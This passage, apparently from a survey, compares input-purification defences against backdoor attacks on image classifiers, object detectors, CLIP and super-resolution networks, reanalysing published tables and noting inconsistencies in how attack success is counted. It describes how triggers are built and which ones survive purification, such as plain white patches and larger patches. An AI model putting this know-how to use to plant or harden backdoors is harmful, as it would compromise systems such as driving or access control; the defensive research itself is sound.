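*DEFUSE* (2026) is closer, because it uses a generative model to detect triggered images by how poorly the model reconstructs them. Its attacker used the generative model to compute a perturbation that made the reconstructions more similar to the originals. Under this attack, the detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.78. Adding random noise to the images raised it to 0.90, but the attacker in this test had not prepared for the noise.

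## What purification costs on clean images and why published results disagree

Purification also alters clean images, so a purifier that stops every attack can still make the classifier worse overall. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues measured how well six purifiers stop attacks and how much they harm the classification of clean images. Their own purifier, SemPurify, had the best results of the six, but no other group seems to have tested it yet.

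### Six purifiers on the same classifiers

Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 for each of five attacks on each of three datasets, with triggers in 5% of the training images. The attacks were a BadNets patch, the PhysicalBA patch, blended noise, a blended cartoon and WaNet's warp. None of the defences could use clean images from the task. The table shows CA / ASR / PA in percent, averaged over the five attacks. The last column shows the time per 256×256 photograph, measured with 50 photographs on an A100 data-centre graphics card.

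| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36 / 99.89 / 10.08 | 98.08 / 99.77 / 5.90 | 86.15 / 89.92 / 18.82 | – |
| ShrinkPad | 65.30 / 21.86 / 43.48 | 51.44 / 8.45 / 44.69 | 77.78 / 20.29 / 58.53 | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 88.27 / 40.32 / 45.92 | 97.34 / 26.23 / 65.74 | 80.66 / 35.66 / 44.79 | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 75.66 / 2.73 / 71.71 | 81.30 / 6.77 / 75.29 | 81.25 / 6.61 / 78.79 | 1.04 |
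| DataElixir | 88.57 / 1.32 / 68.94 | 94.83 / 13.62 / 34.34 | 86.25 / 34.37 / 55.73 | 15.3 |
| SampDetox | 78.13 / 0.90 / 74.45 | 51.94 / 5.27 / 46.98 | 85.65 / 29.44 / 59.05 | 12.2 |
| SemPurify | 86.29 / 1.19 / 85.00 | 90.81 / 2.35 / 85.76 | 83.71 / 3.18 / 82.57 | 0.51 |

SemPurify beat the next best defence by more than 10 points of PA on the two sets of small images, but by only 3.8 points on Imagenette. Yu and colleagues report one figure per test, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if they retrained the classifiers. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repeated their TRIM experiments on similar photographs with five random seeds, CA typically varied by about one point. The 3.8-point lead is therefore probably real, but a lead of one or two points would be weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

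The times differ by a factor of more than 3,000. At these speeds, one graphics card could process about 18 million photographs a day with ShrinkPad, 170,000 with SemPurify and 5,700 with DataElixir. Only ShrinkPad is fast enough to keep up with a camera that records 30 frames a second, which allows 0.033 seconds per frame. SemPurify needs the most memory, at 5.8 gigabytes, compared with 1.7 for SampDetox and 0.1 for ShrinkPad.

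### Reading the three rates together

On GTSRB, SampDetox had a lower ASR than ZIP (5.27% against 6.77%), but the classifier gave the true label for only 46.98% of triggered signs after SampDetox, compared with 75.29% after ZIP. SampDetox's CA was only 51.94%, about five points above its accuracy on triggered signs, which shows that most of the errors came from the rewriting rather than the backdoor. ShrinkPad had much the same effect on this dataset. In the SampDetox abstract, Yang and colleagues note that stronger noise also destroys an image's content.

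BDMAE has the opposite problem of leaving many triggers in place. Its CA of 97.34% on GTSRB is the highest of the six because it changes most images very little. Its averages, including a PA of 45.92%, combine near-complete successes with near-complete failures, so they don't describe individual cases well. On CIFAR-10, its PA was 86.17% for the BadNets patch and 2.80% for the blended cartoon. On Imagenette, WaNet still succeeded about 98% of the time.

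DataElixir's CA is also excellent, with no loss on Imagenette, but this is weak evidence of good rewriting because most clean images are never rewritten. On Imagenette, its detector evidently missed nearly all photographs with blended noise and many with the PhysicalBA patch, which still had an ASR of 46.23%. Even when the detector works, the rewriting can fail. For the BadNets patch on GTSRB, ASR was 2.49%, but the classifier labeled only 41.73% of the triggered signs correctly.

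### Rates that count different images

Some figures in the table aren't fully comparable, because Yu and colleagues include target-class images in the undefended PA but seem to leave them out for some of the defences. After BDMAE, the cartoon's ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 97.00%, so PA should be near 10% if it included the target class, but the reported figure is 2.80%. The figures for DataElixir and SampDetox against blended noise on Imagenette (3.12% and 1.90%) have the same problem. ShrinkPad's PA evidently includes the target class, because its PA and ASR against PhysicalBA on CIFAR-10 add up to 108.64%.

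A second comparison from 2026 has a similar inconsistency. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) tested its own defence alongside ShrinkPad, ZIP and SampDetox against ten attacks. The defence shrinks the image and enlarges it again with a super-resolution network, which is trained to add plausible detail to small images. If this doesn't change the classifier's label, the defence tries removing one band of frequencies at a time.

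On GTSRB, Miah and Bi report that ZIP gave 92.8% of the images with WaNet's trigger their true label and 14.1% the target label. These add up to 106.9%, so some images from the target class must count towards both. The figures for Lite-BD seem to leave such images out. With one of its two super-resolution networks, Lite-BD had a PA of 91.6% and an ASR of 0.4% against the label-consistent attack, which would be impossible if correctly labelled target-class images counted towards ASR. The better version of Lite-BD had an average ASR of 20.0% on GTSRB, against 24.2% for SampDetox, whose figures also seem to include the target class. Lite-BD could lose this lead if both methods' figures treated the target class the same way. SampDetox already had the higher PA, at 78.3% against 68.0%.

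### How many images must carry a trigger

A defender who wants the highest overall accuracy can work out when rewriting everything is worthwhile. Let q be the share of incoming images that carry a trigger. If CA₀ and PA₀ are the rates without the defence and CA₁ and PA₁ the rates with it, overall accuracy is

without the defence: (1 − q) · CA₀ + q · PA₀

with the defence: (1 − q) · CA₁ + q · PA₁

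The second is larger when

q > (CA₀ − CA₁) / [(CA₀ − CA₁) + (PA₁ − PA₀)]

The threshold is thus the CA lost divided by the sum of the CA lost and the PA gained. On Imagenette, SemPurify loses 2.44 points of CA and gains 63.75 points of PA, so the threshold is 2.44 / 66.19, or about 3.7%. The next table gives the threshold for every defence, calculated from Yu and colleagues' averages.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
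|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 42% | 55% | 17% |
| BDMAE | 3.0% | 1.2% | 17% |
| ZIP | 18% | 19% | 7.6% |
| DataElixir | 1.3% | 10% | 0% |
| SampDetox | 15% | 53% | 1.2% |
| SemPurify | 3.9% | 8.3% | 3.7% |

These figures are approximate. The published averages for CA without a defence include a classifier with no backdoor, and excluding it lowers SemPurify's threshold on Imagenette to 3.5%. Excluding the target class from PA without a defence would lower SampDetox's threshold on GTSRB from 53% to about 50%.

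SemPurify raises overall accuracy on Imagenette only if more than 3.7% of images, or about one in 27, carry a trigger, and few services are likely to receive that many. If 1% of the images carried a trigger, SemPurify would lower overall accuracy from 85.5% to 83.7%. On GTSRB, more than half of the traffic signs would have to carry a trigger before SampDetox improved overall accuracy.

However, a defence with a low threshold can still let many attacks succeed. On Imagenette, SampDetox has a lower threshold than SemPurify because it hardly affects clean photographs, but it leaves an ASR of 29.44%. It also gives higher overall accuracy than SemPurify as long as fewer than about 7.6% of the images carry a trigger. Judged by overall accuracy alone, an operator who expects few attacks should therefore choose SampDetox, even though it stops fewer of them, or no defence at all.

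### Weighing an attack against an ordinary mistake

Overall accuracy weights all errors equally, but someone who installs a backdoor presumably has a lot to gain from one particular error. The attacker also chooses when it happens. An ordinary mistake on one frame of a video may disappear in the next, while a sticker on a stop sign can keep causing the error as the car approaches.

Suppose a service receives a million photographs like those in Imagenette, and 1,000 of them carry a trigger. SemPurify would cause about 24,400 additional errors on clean photographs. It would also stop roughly 870 triggered photographs from receiving the target label, about 640 of which would get their true label back. The defence is worthwhile if the attacker's label does at least 28 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That probably isn't true of software that sorts holiday pictures, but it could easily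 be true of a face recognition system that opens a door, where an ordinary mistake means trying again and a successful attack lets in an intruder.

The same calculation is much less favourable for SampDetox on traffic signs. With 1,000 triggers among a million signs, it would cause about 460,000 additional errors while preventing fewer than 1,000 attacks. An attack would have to be nearly 500 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake for purification to be worthwhile, but misreading an ordinary stop sign can be just as dangerous as misreading one with a sticker.

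The defender can lose less CA by running a detector first and rewriting only the images it flags. If the detector flags a share f of clean images and a share d of triggered ones, the CA lost is multiplied by f and the PA gained by d. With a made-up detector that flags 5% of clean images and 90% of triggered ones, SemPurify's threshold on Imagenette falls from 3.7% to about 0.2%. In the example with a million photographs, an attack would need to be only about twice as harmful as an ordinary mistake. This assumes the flagged images are no harder to restore than the others. A tenth of the triggers would still get through unchanged, and DataElixir's results on Imagenette show how many more a real detector can miss.

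### Why ShrinkPad cost 3 points in one paper and 30 in another

These calculations are only as reliable as their CA and PA figures, which vary widely between papers. The table shows, in percent, how ShrinkPad affected classifiers with an ordinary BadNets backdoor. The row for Qiu and colleagues comes from the DeepSweep experiments.

| Dataset and test | CA before | CA after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
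| CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues, VGG-19 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, ResNet-50 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Miah and Bi, ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 69.9 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 88.4 | 58.0 | 2.9 |
| GTSRB, Qiu and colleagues | 96.0 | 94.5 | 8.0 |
| GTSRB, Yu and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 98.3 | 41.8 | 3.3 |
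| GTSRB, Miah and Bi, VGG-11 | 94.7 | 9.1 | 16.2 |

ResNet-34 lost 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 in 2020 and 30.4 points in 2026, so the network design can't explain the difference. The random shifts that Li and colleagues used in training probably explain much of it.

Yu and colleagues' accuracies before the defence suggest that their ordinary classifiers were trained without random shifts and flips. On CIFAR-10, these classifiers reached about 88%, while the one with the PhysicalBA backdoor, which lost only about 3 points under ShrinkPad, reached 94.59% with the same network design. Training with random shifts and flips commonly improves CIFAR-10 accuracy by about that much, and there is no obvious reason why a backdoor would. The PhysicalBA classifier was also about five points more accurate than the others on Imagenette, where it again lost little accuracy under ShrinkPad. It had no such advantage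 on GTSRB, where ShrinkPad greatly reduced its accuracy.

Miah and Bi's results are harder to explain. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 95.0% without a defence, which is hard to achieve without augmentation, but it lost 25 points with one. They may have shrunk the images further. Their CA of 9.1% on GTSRB is close to guessing, and a four-pixel reduction seems unlikely to have caused this when Qiu and colleagues' classifier lost only 1.5 points.

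None of the three 2026 papers gives the shrinking size in its description of the experiments. Yu and colleagues copied some settings from ZIP's experiments and took the rest from *BackdoorBox*, where an example by Li and colleagues shrinks 32-pixel images by four pixels. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 8.4 decibels between the original images and ShrinkPad's output, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 97 brightness levels per pixel. If they measured this on Imagenette, as their example pictures suggest, they must have shrunk the photographs by more than four pixels, because a four-pixel black frame would cover only 3% of each photograph, too little to produce that difference.

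### ZIP against a blended trigger

Published results for ZIP disagree most on large photographs with a blended trigger. Yu and colleagues report an ASR of 4.58% on Imagenette after the defence, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 88.12% on ImageNet-10. The two datasets are almost certainly the same, because they have the same classes and the same number of images (9,469 for training and 3,925 for validation). Both groups also resized the photographs to 256×256 pixels, so resolution can't explain the difference.

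The triggers may have differed. Yu and colleagues blended random noise into the whole photograph at a strength of 0.2. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't give a strength, and they describe the triggers in this test as 3×3 pixels. A stronger pattern would be harder to remove, but a faint 3×3 patch should be easier, because ZIP's blurring would spread its weak signal over a few blocks. If the stated size applies to this trigger, the high ASR is harder to explain. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also poisoned 10% of the training images rather than 5%, which might have made the backdoor respond to weaker remnants of the trigger.

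Training augmentation doesn't look like the main cause. ShrinkPad lowered clean accuracy by at least ten points on both groups' classifiers backdoored with the blended trigger, so probably neither group had trained on shifted and shrunken photographs.

ZIP lowered CA by 4.6 points in Yu and colleagues' test and by 20.1 points in the other, which suggests that the two groups ran it differently. A diffusion model poorly suited to the photographs could explain the lost accuracy, but it should also have distorted the trigger.

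ZIP's settings could explain why the trigger survived. When Shi and colleagues used greyscale conversion instead of blurring on Imagenette, ASR was 10.79% for BadNets, 99.40% for blended noise and 17.51% for PhysicalBA. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 13.23%, 88.12% and 20.03% for the corresponding attacks. The similar pattern suggests Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used greyscale conversion on the large photographs. Applying the correction at full strength in every step could have a similar effect, since blended noise also survived when Shi and colleagues did this. Neither explanation accounts for all of the lost CA, and only a new run with known settings could confirm either.

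### Larger patches and different diffusion models

Some disagreements are easier to explain because the tests used triggers of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, ZIP cut the ASR of a BadNets patch to 0.90% in Yu and colleagues' test, but the attack still succeeded every time in Miah and Bi's. ASR after SampDetox was 1.04% in the first test and 98.8% in the second. Yu and colleagues used a 2×2 patch and Miah and Bi a 6×6 one, which covers nine times the area. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarged the BadNets patch from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels within one study, ASR after ZIP rose from 5.56% to 39.12%, and for their physical patch it rose from 23.66% to 71.12%.

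Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models may reconstruct the larger patch. This is expected for ZIP, since wide patches survive its blurring. Yu and colleagues' low attack success rate therefore applies to very small patches. Their comparison doesn't include larger patches on CIFAR-10, and ZIP might rank quite differently if it did.

Miah and Bi's results also support the suspicion that SampDetox ruined traffic signs in Yu and colleagues' tests because its diffusion model had not trained on traffic signs. For the BadNets, blended and WaNet attacks on GTSRB, SampDetox lowered CA by 43 to 50 points in Yu and colleagues' tests, but by only about 6 points in Miah and Bi's. Miah and Bi write that their diffusion models for SampDetox and ZIP had trained on the evaluation datasets. SampDetox's break-even threshold of 53% therefore applies only to a defender with no data from the task.

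SampDetox's ASR for BadNets was 24.2% with the better diffusion model and 4.06% with the weaker one. The larger patch and the way Miah and Bi counted ASR may account for part of the difference. A classifier that can't recognise the damaged signs may also fail to recognise the trigger, which could partly explain the low ASR in Yu and colleagues' test.

Lite-BD, which uses super-resolution networks trained on unrelated pictures, lowered average clean accuracy (CA) on CIFAR-10 by about five points. It treats any label change after shrinking an image or removing a frequency band as a sign of a trigger, so a clean image has to keep its label through all of these steps. On GTSRB, its better version lowered the WaNet classifier's CA from 94.9% to 61.3%. BDMAE and TRIM can also mistake a label change for a sign of a trigger when they remove part of an object.

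Measured times also disagree. Miah and Bi report that Lite-BD took 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and was 123 times faster than SampDetox. But SampDetox took about 5 seconds for most attacks, which would make Lite-BD about 100 times faster. Their time for ZIP also varied from 0.99 to 6.38 seconds across attacks, although ZIP does the same work whatever the trigger is. Other programs running on the machine may have slowed some of the tests. ShrinkPad's times are more consistent. Yu and colleagues report 4.7 milliseconds, which is within the range that Ahlers and colleagues measured.

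### What a fair test would report

Several of these disagreements would have been easy to resolve if the papers had described their experiments in more detail. A fair test would report at least the following:

- **The classifier's training.** This includes any random shifts or flips, and whether the attacker stamped the trigger before or after them. ShrinkPad's cost depends heavily on this.
- **The trigger's size, strength and position.** Testing several sizes would show where a defence begins to fail, which a single 2×2 patch can't do.
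- **The purifier's settings and the training data of its generator.** The tester should fix the settings before running the attacks, since a real defender doesn't know which one to expect.
- **CA, ASR and PA for each attack, counted over stated images.** The simplest choice is to leave the target class out of both ASR and PA, for every defence and for the undefended classifier.
- **Results for a classifier without a backdoor.** Yu and colleagues trained one for each dataset but report its accuracy only without a defence. Running triggered images through the purifier and then this classifier would also show how many errors come from damaged content, because there is no backdoor to cause them.
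- **Several training runs for every method.** Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repeated only their own.

Before testing an older defence on a new trigger, the tester should also try to reproduce its published result under the original conditions. Otherwise, if ZIP leaves an ASR of 88% instead of the published 8%, a reader can't tell whether the new trigger is harder to remove or the new set-up is at fault.

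The tester should also name any changes to a method, as Yu and colleagues do for DataElixir. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a version of BDMAE that keeps only the part based on structural similarity. The omitted label-based score contributed most to the defense against small patches, so a poor result for the shortened version would be little evidence against the original.

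## Purifying inputs to detectors, image-text encoders and image generators

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, and that label often stays the same if purification blurs a small detail or shifts the picture slightly. An object detector returns a list of objects, each with a class, a confidence score and a rectangular box marking its position. A purifier that removes one distant pedestrian from a street scene has therefore failed, even if everything else looks right. A super-resolution network, which enlarges pictures, depends on its input even more closely, because any detail the purifier invents can reappear in the output.

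### Attack aims and scores for object detectors

*BadDet* (2022) described several things an attacker might want from a backdoored detector. Later work usually groups them into three:

- In an object misclassification attack (OMA), the detector marks an object's position correctly but gives it the wrong class.
- In an object disappearance attack (ODA), it leaves the object out of the list.
- In an object generation attack (OGA), it reports an object that isn't there, such as a person on an empty highway, which could make a self-driving car brake.

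Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. In the tests below, a detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5. This threshold is strict for small objects. If a 100×100-pixel box is three pixels too far right and three too low, its IoU is still 0.89, but the same error with a 10×10 box gives an IoU of 0.32, so the detection counts as wrong.

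Mean average precision (mAP) combines detections into one number. For each class, testers sort the detections by confidence and go down the list. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the detector reports three. In order of confidence, the first detection is correct, the second marks a bush, and the third is correct. Precision is 1 at the first dog and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is about 0.83.

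mAP can stay high even when an attack succeeds. COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 80 classes, so an attack that made a detector miss every person would lower mAP by at most 1.25 points. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) notes that duplicate or misplaced boxes can also lower mAP when no object has disappeared. ASR can mislead too, because a detector may report the same object twice, once with the attacker's class and once with the true one.

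### ODPure's 45 versions of each image

Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, present what they describe as the first input purifier for object detectors. It is a black-box defence that needs only the detector's boxes, classes and scores. When they damaged triggered images in different ways, defocus blur sharply weakened the trigger, while a change of contrast hardly affected it. Accuracy on ordinary objects fell more evenly. ODPure therefore uses many kinds of damage:

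1. Make 45 versions of the image, using 15 corruptions at three strengths each. These include noise, blur, simulated snow and fog, pixelation and JPEG compression.
2. Restore each version with DiffBIR, a published network for repairing photographs. Its first part removes the damage, and its second part uses Stable Diffusion to add sharp detail.
3. Run the suspect detector on all 45 restored images and pool the boxes.
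4. Within each class, group boxes that lie close together, discard those that belong to no group, and keep the most confident box from each group.

The distance between two boxes is

D = 1 − IoU + √((Δx² + Δy²)/2)

where Δx and Δy are the distances between their centres as fractions of the image's width and height. Boxes are neighbours if D is at most 0.5, and a group needs at least ten boxes. If each version produces no more than one box per object, an object has to appear in about ten of the 45 versions.

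Ten is far less than the majority used when voting on a classifier's labels. Suppose a trigger hides a pedestrian, and each version independently has a 30% chance of disabling the trigger. A majority vote would almost never recover the pedestrian, but a threshold of ten does so about 91% of the time. The low threshold is a drawback against OGA, because a false object also needs to appear only ten times to be kept.

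### Results on COCO and VOC

Zeng, Duan and colleagues tested two common detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 classes. The target class was "person". The main trigger was a half-transparent chessboard patch, 29×29 pixels for OMA and ODA and 15×15 for OGA. The table gives the COCO results in percent.

| Attack and detector | mAP, clean images | mAP / ASR, no defence | mAP / ASR, ODPure |
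|---|---|---|---|
| OMA, YOLOv5 | 52.8 | 0.4 / 94.6 | 52.0 / 1.5 |
| OMA, Faster R-CNN | 49.7 | 6.3 / 91.9 | 47.0 / 16.3 |
| ODA, YOLOv5 | 54.0 | 52.4 / 99.9 | 54.1 / 25.4 |
| ODA, Faster R-CNN | 50.9 | 50.3 / 81.7 | 51.4 / 28.0 |
| OGA, YOLOv5 | 53.0 | 52.8 / 99.8 | 54.4 / 0.0 |
| OGA, Faster R-CNN | 48.9 | 49.1 / 95.4 | 49.5 / 0.0 |

The results on VOC were similar, with a final ASR of 2.0% and 17.4% for OMA, about 20% for ODA and zero for OGA. Disappearance was the hardest attack to undo on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Some of the remaining failures may be due to damage from purification rather than the trigger, since the detector also misses a person whom the purifier has made unrecognisable. The tables do not report mAP separately for trigger-free images after purification, which would be the counterpart of CA. The ODA and OGA rows offer indirect evidence that the loss in mAP is small,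 because those attacks leave most objects unaffected.

The researchers also removed parts of the defence in turn, using YOLOv5 under ODA. The table gives mAP / ASR in percent.

| Version | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.6 / 96.5 | 52.4 / 99.9 |
| One blurred version, restored | 72.8 / 37.4 | 51.5 / 30.0 |
| All 45 versions, no restoration | 51.5 / 88.2 | 51.4 / 94.5 |
| One restored version, chosen at random | 69.1 / 47.7 | 45.9 / 38.4 |
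| Full ODPure | 76.7 / 20.8 | 54.1 / 25.4 |

Without restoration, the defence hardly worked. In SampDetox's results on classifiers, by contrast, noise alone seemed to stop the backdoors. ODA fails only if the trigger is disabled and the detector also recognises the object.

On COCO, using all 45 versions instead of a single blurred one improved ASR by less than five points. The researchers chose that blur because it worked best against this trigger, but a real defender wouldn't be able to choose it that way. The extra versions helped more on VOC, where they also raised mAP above its level on clean images. Zeng, Duan and colleagues attribute such gains to sharper images, though pooling the detections probably contributes too, since a single restored version gained much less.

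ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, nearly all of it for restoration. That figure may cover all 45 versions of the image or only one. If it covers all 45, each version takes a third of a second, which is less than SemPurify needs for one small photograph on a faster card. If it covers only one, a full run takes more than 11 minutes. Either way, ODPure is far too slow for a moving car, and the researchers suggest using it for offline safety audits or checks in the cloud until faster diffusion models are available.

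They also ran ZIP on the OMA model for YOLOv5 and COCO. ZIP's ASR was 2.8%, close to ODPure's 1.5%, but its mAP was only 30.6%. The paper presents this as a fall from 52.8%, the detector's mAP on clean images. If ZIP's figure is for triggered images, as ODPure's seems to be, ZIP raised mAP from 0.4%. Its mAP was still much lower than ODPure's, probably because blurring destroys small objects. With 4×4 blocks, a pedestrian ten pixels wide is two or three blocks across. As with classifiers, a detector can have a low ASR and still produce many wrong outputs.

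### White squares, stickers and invisible patterns

Blurring easily removes a fine chessboard trigger, so Zeng, Duan and colleagues also tried a plain white patch and a picture of a red and white Poké Ball, both 15×15 pixels. They call these adaptive attacks, although they chose the patterns by hand and did not optimise them against the defence. The table gives ASR on COCO after ODPure, in percent.

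| Attack and detector | Chessboard | Poké Ball | White patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMA, YOLOv5 | 1.5 | 31.1 | 62.3 |
| OMA, Faster R-CNN | 16.3 | 34.9 | 70.9 |
| ODA, YOLOv5 | 25.4 | 26.2 | 56.4 |
| ODA, Faster R-CNN | 28.0 | 21.3 | 38.5 |
| OGA, YOLOv5 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 57.0 |
| OGA, Faster R-CNN | 0.0 | 12.0 | 51.2 |

The paper claims that ODPure still cuts the attack success rate by over 60% against the white patch, but its figures for COCO and VOC show relative reductions of 22% to 56%. Plain shapes also survived blurring and compression in the classification experiments, so this weakness carries over to object detection, even though ODPure uses 15 corruptions and a diffusion model.

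With the white patch, ASR and mAP could both be high. For OMA on VOC with Faster R-CNN, they were 72.6% and 74.6% after purification. Average precision can't exceed recall, so if 72.6% of the objects had lost their true label, mAP could be no more than about 27%, assuming the failures were spread evenly over the classes. Most of these objects must therefore have kept a correct box alongside the false one. ODPure allows this because it groups the boxes of each class separately. Classification has no equivalent, since each image gets a single label. With both boxes present, a car's software would have to determine whether the object is a dog or a person.

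Dunnett and colleagues make a stronger attack on detectors by adding a penalty during training whenever the detector confidently gives a triggered object its true class. They found no level of JPEG compression that greatly reduced ASR without a large loss of mAP. In their misclassification attack, even the best setting left ASR above 60%. JPEG is therefore as unreliable for detectors as for classifiers. ODPure's tests also used only patch triggers, while *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) describes invisible triggers for all three attack aims.

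### CLIP and a trigger that changes the captions

CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". One network turns the picture x into a list of numbers f(x), and another turns the caption for each class i into a list gᵢ. The probability of class i is

p(i) = exp(sim(f(x), gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f(x), gⱼ)/τ)

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists point in the same direction, and τ sets how strongly the probabilities react to differences.

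*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) attacks a customer who pays someone else to adapt CLIP to a task. The attacker leaves CLIP's own parameters unchanged and needs only 16 images per class. A small added network uses the image's features to generate the start of each caption, replacing fixed words such as "a photo of". The attacker trains this network together with a faint noise pattern, so that the trigger changes both the image features f(x) and every caption's features gᵢ. Both changes depend on the noise in the image, so a purifier that removes it prevents both.

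Yu and colleagues tested six purifiers against this attack on the image datasets Caltech101 (about a hundred kinds of object) and OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds). The table gives CA / ASR / PA in percent.

| Defence | Caltech101 | OxfordPets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.00 / 98.30 / 2.60 | 96.00 / 99.30 / 5.50 |
| ShrinkPad | 91.70 / 0.90 / 91.00 | 93.40 / 47.90 / 51.30 |
| BDMAE | 86.24 / 35.59 / 57.97 | 86.80 / 49.33 / 48.99 |
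| ZIP | 90.70 / 1.10 / 90.70 | 90.20 / 5.70 / 90.40 |
| DataElixir | 90.39 / 0.33 / 91.27 | 95.02 / 6.26 / 91.44 |
| SampDetox | 90.61 / 0.33 / 91.16 | 89.26 / 4.08 / 92.11 |
| SemPurify | 91.30 / 0.20 / 91.30 | 93.40 / 3.20 / 93.30 |

SemPurify had the lowest ASR and highest PA on both datasets, but its lead on Caltech101 matters little because five of the six defences had a PA between 90.70% and 91.30%, and ShrinkPad came within 0.3 points of SemPurify in about a hundredth of the time. On OxfordPets, the ASR was still 47.90% with ShrinkPad. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference between the datasets. The attacker trains a new noise pattern for each one, and the OxfordPets pattern may be more robust to shifting and shrinking.

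BDMAE's failure was predictable, since it also misses faint patterns that cover a classifier's whole input. More surprisingly, ShrinkPad lowered CA by only 0.3 and 2.6 points here, compared with an average of 24 points on the same group's CIFAR-10 classifiers. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, which presumably showed objects at many sizes and positions, so the small drop fits the earlier evidence that ShrinkPad's effect on CA depends on how the classifier was trained. ZIP and SampDetox lowered accuracy more on pet breeds than on Caltech101's objects, probably because telling breeds apart requires fine detail.

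A defender can also use CLIP's features to find the trigger. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes CLIPGuard, which needs the features f(x) as well as the label. CLIPGuard masks each cell of an 8×8 grid in turn and measures how far the features move. It outlines segments only in the most sensitive cells, repaints each segment, and scores it by how far the features move and how much the image's similarity to its best-matching captions drops. It keeps the repainted version of segments with high scores.

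On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CLIPGuard cut average ASR from 98.41% to 3.22% over four standard attacks. CA fell from 90.04% to 83.95%, perhaps because masking part of the real object also moves the features. CLIPGuard also cut ASR from 98.23% to 3.34% for a different attack called BadCLIP. This attack poisons CLIP's training data, so the result isn't comparable with those of Yu and colleagues, whose attack has the same name. Restricting the search to sensitive cells reduced the time per STL-10 image from 2.98 to 0.16 seconds.

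### Super-resolution and accurate pixels

A generator that starts from a text prompt has no input image to purify, so the tests concern networks that turn one image into another. As *BadSR* (2025) points out, super-resolution has no classes, and the "label" of a training image is a whole high-resolution picture. An attacker can therefore choose an entire picture as the target. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) train a network F with the loss

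L = ‖F(x) − y‖ + ‖F(x + t) − y_b‖

Here x is the small input picture, y its correct large version, t a faint trigger, and y_b the attacker's picture, which shows a bug in their experiments. They compute the trigger in advance so that it already pushes the network's output towards the bug.

Yu and colleagues used this attack on EDSR, a standard super-resolution network, and measured structural similarity (SSIM) on Set14, which has only 14 pictures. The first column compares the output for clean inputs with the correct picture, and the second compares the output for triggered inputs with the bug.

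| Defence | Similarity to correct picture, clean input | Similarity to bug, triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| BDMAE | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| ZIP | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| DataElixir | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| SampDetox | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| SemPurify | 0.78 | 0.20 |

SemPurify did best on both measures, but even its drop from 0.89 to 0.78 is serious for a network whose purpose is accurate detail. A super-resolution network enlarges small errors that a classifier can ignore, such as a slightly wrong roof on a church. The defences that best preserved CA in classification did badly in super-resolution. DataElixir, for example, hardly affected CA on CIFAR-10 but lowered similarity on clean inputs to 0.61.

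The second column doesn't show whether the correct picture comes back, since a grey square would also look unlike the bug. Yu and colleagues don't report the counterpart of PA, which would be the similarity between the output for triggered inputs and the correct picture. They also don't report how similar an ordinary output is to the bug, so it's unclear how far 0.20 is from complete removal. In their example pictures, SemPurify mostly suppresses the bug, but the bug remains visible after the other four defences.

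SemPurify's restorer was built for super-resolution, so a user who trusts it to purify the input could also use it to enlarge the picture, and may not need the suspect network at all.

A restoration network downloaded to protect a detector can itself be backdoored. Jiang and colleagues also trained a denoiser that adds an adversarial perturbation to its output when its input contains a trigger. The perturbation causes a clean classifier or detector to make a mistake, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. DIFF2 showed the same danger for diffusion purifiers.
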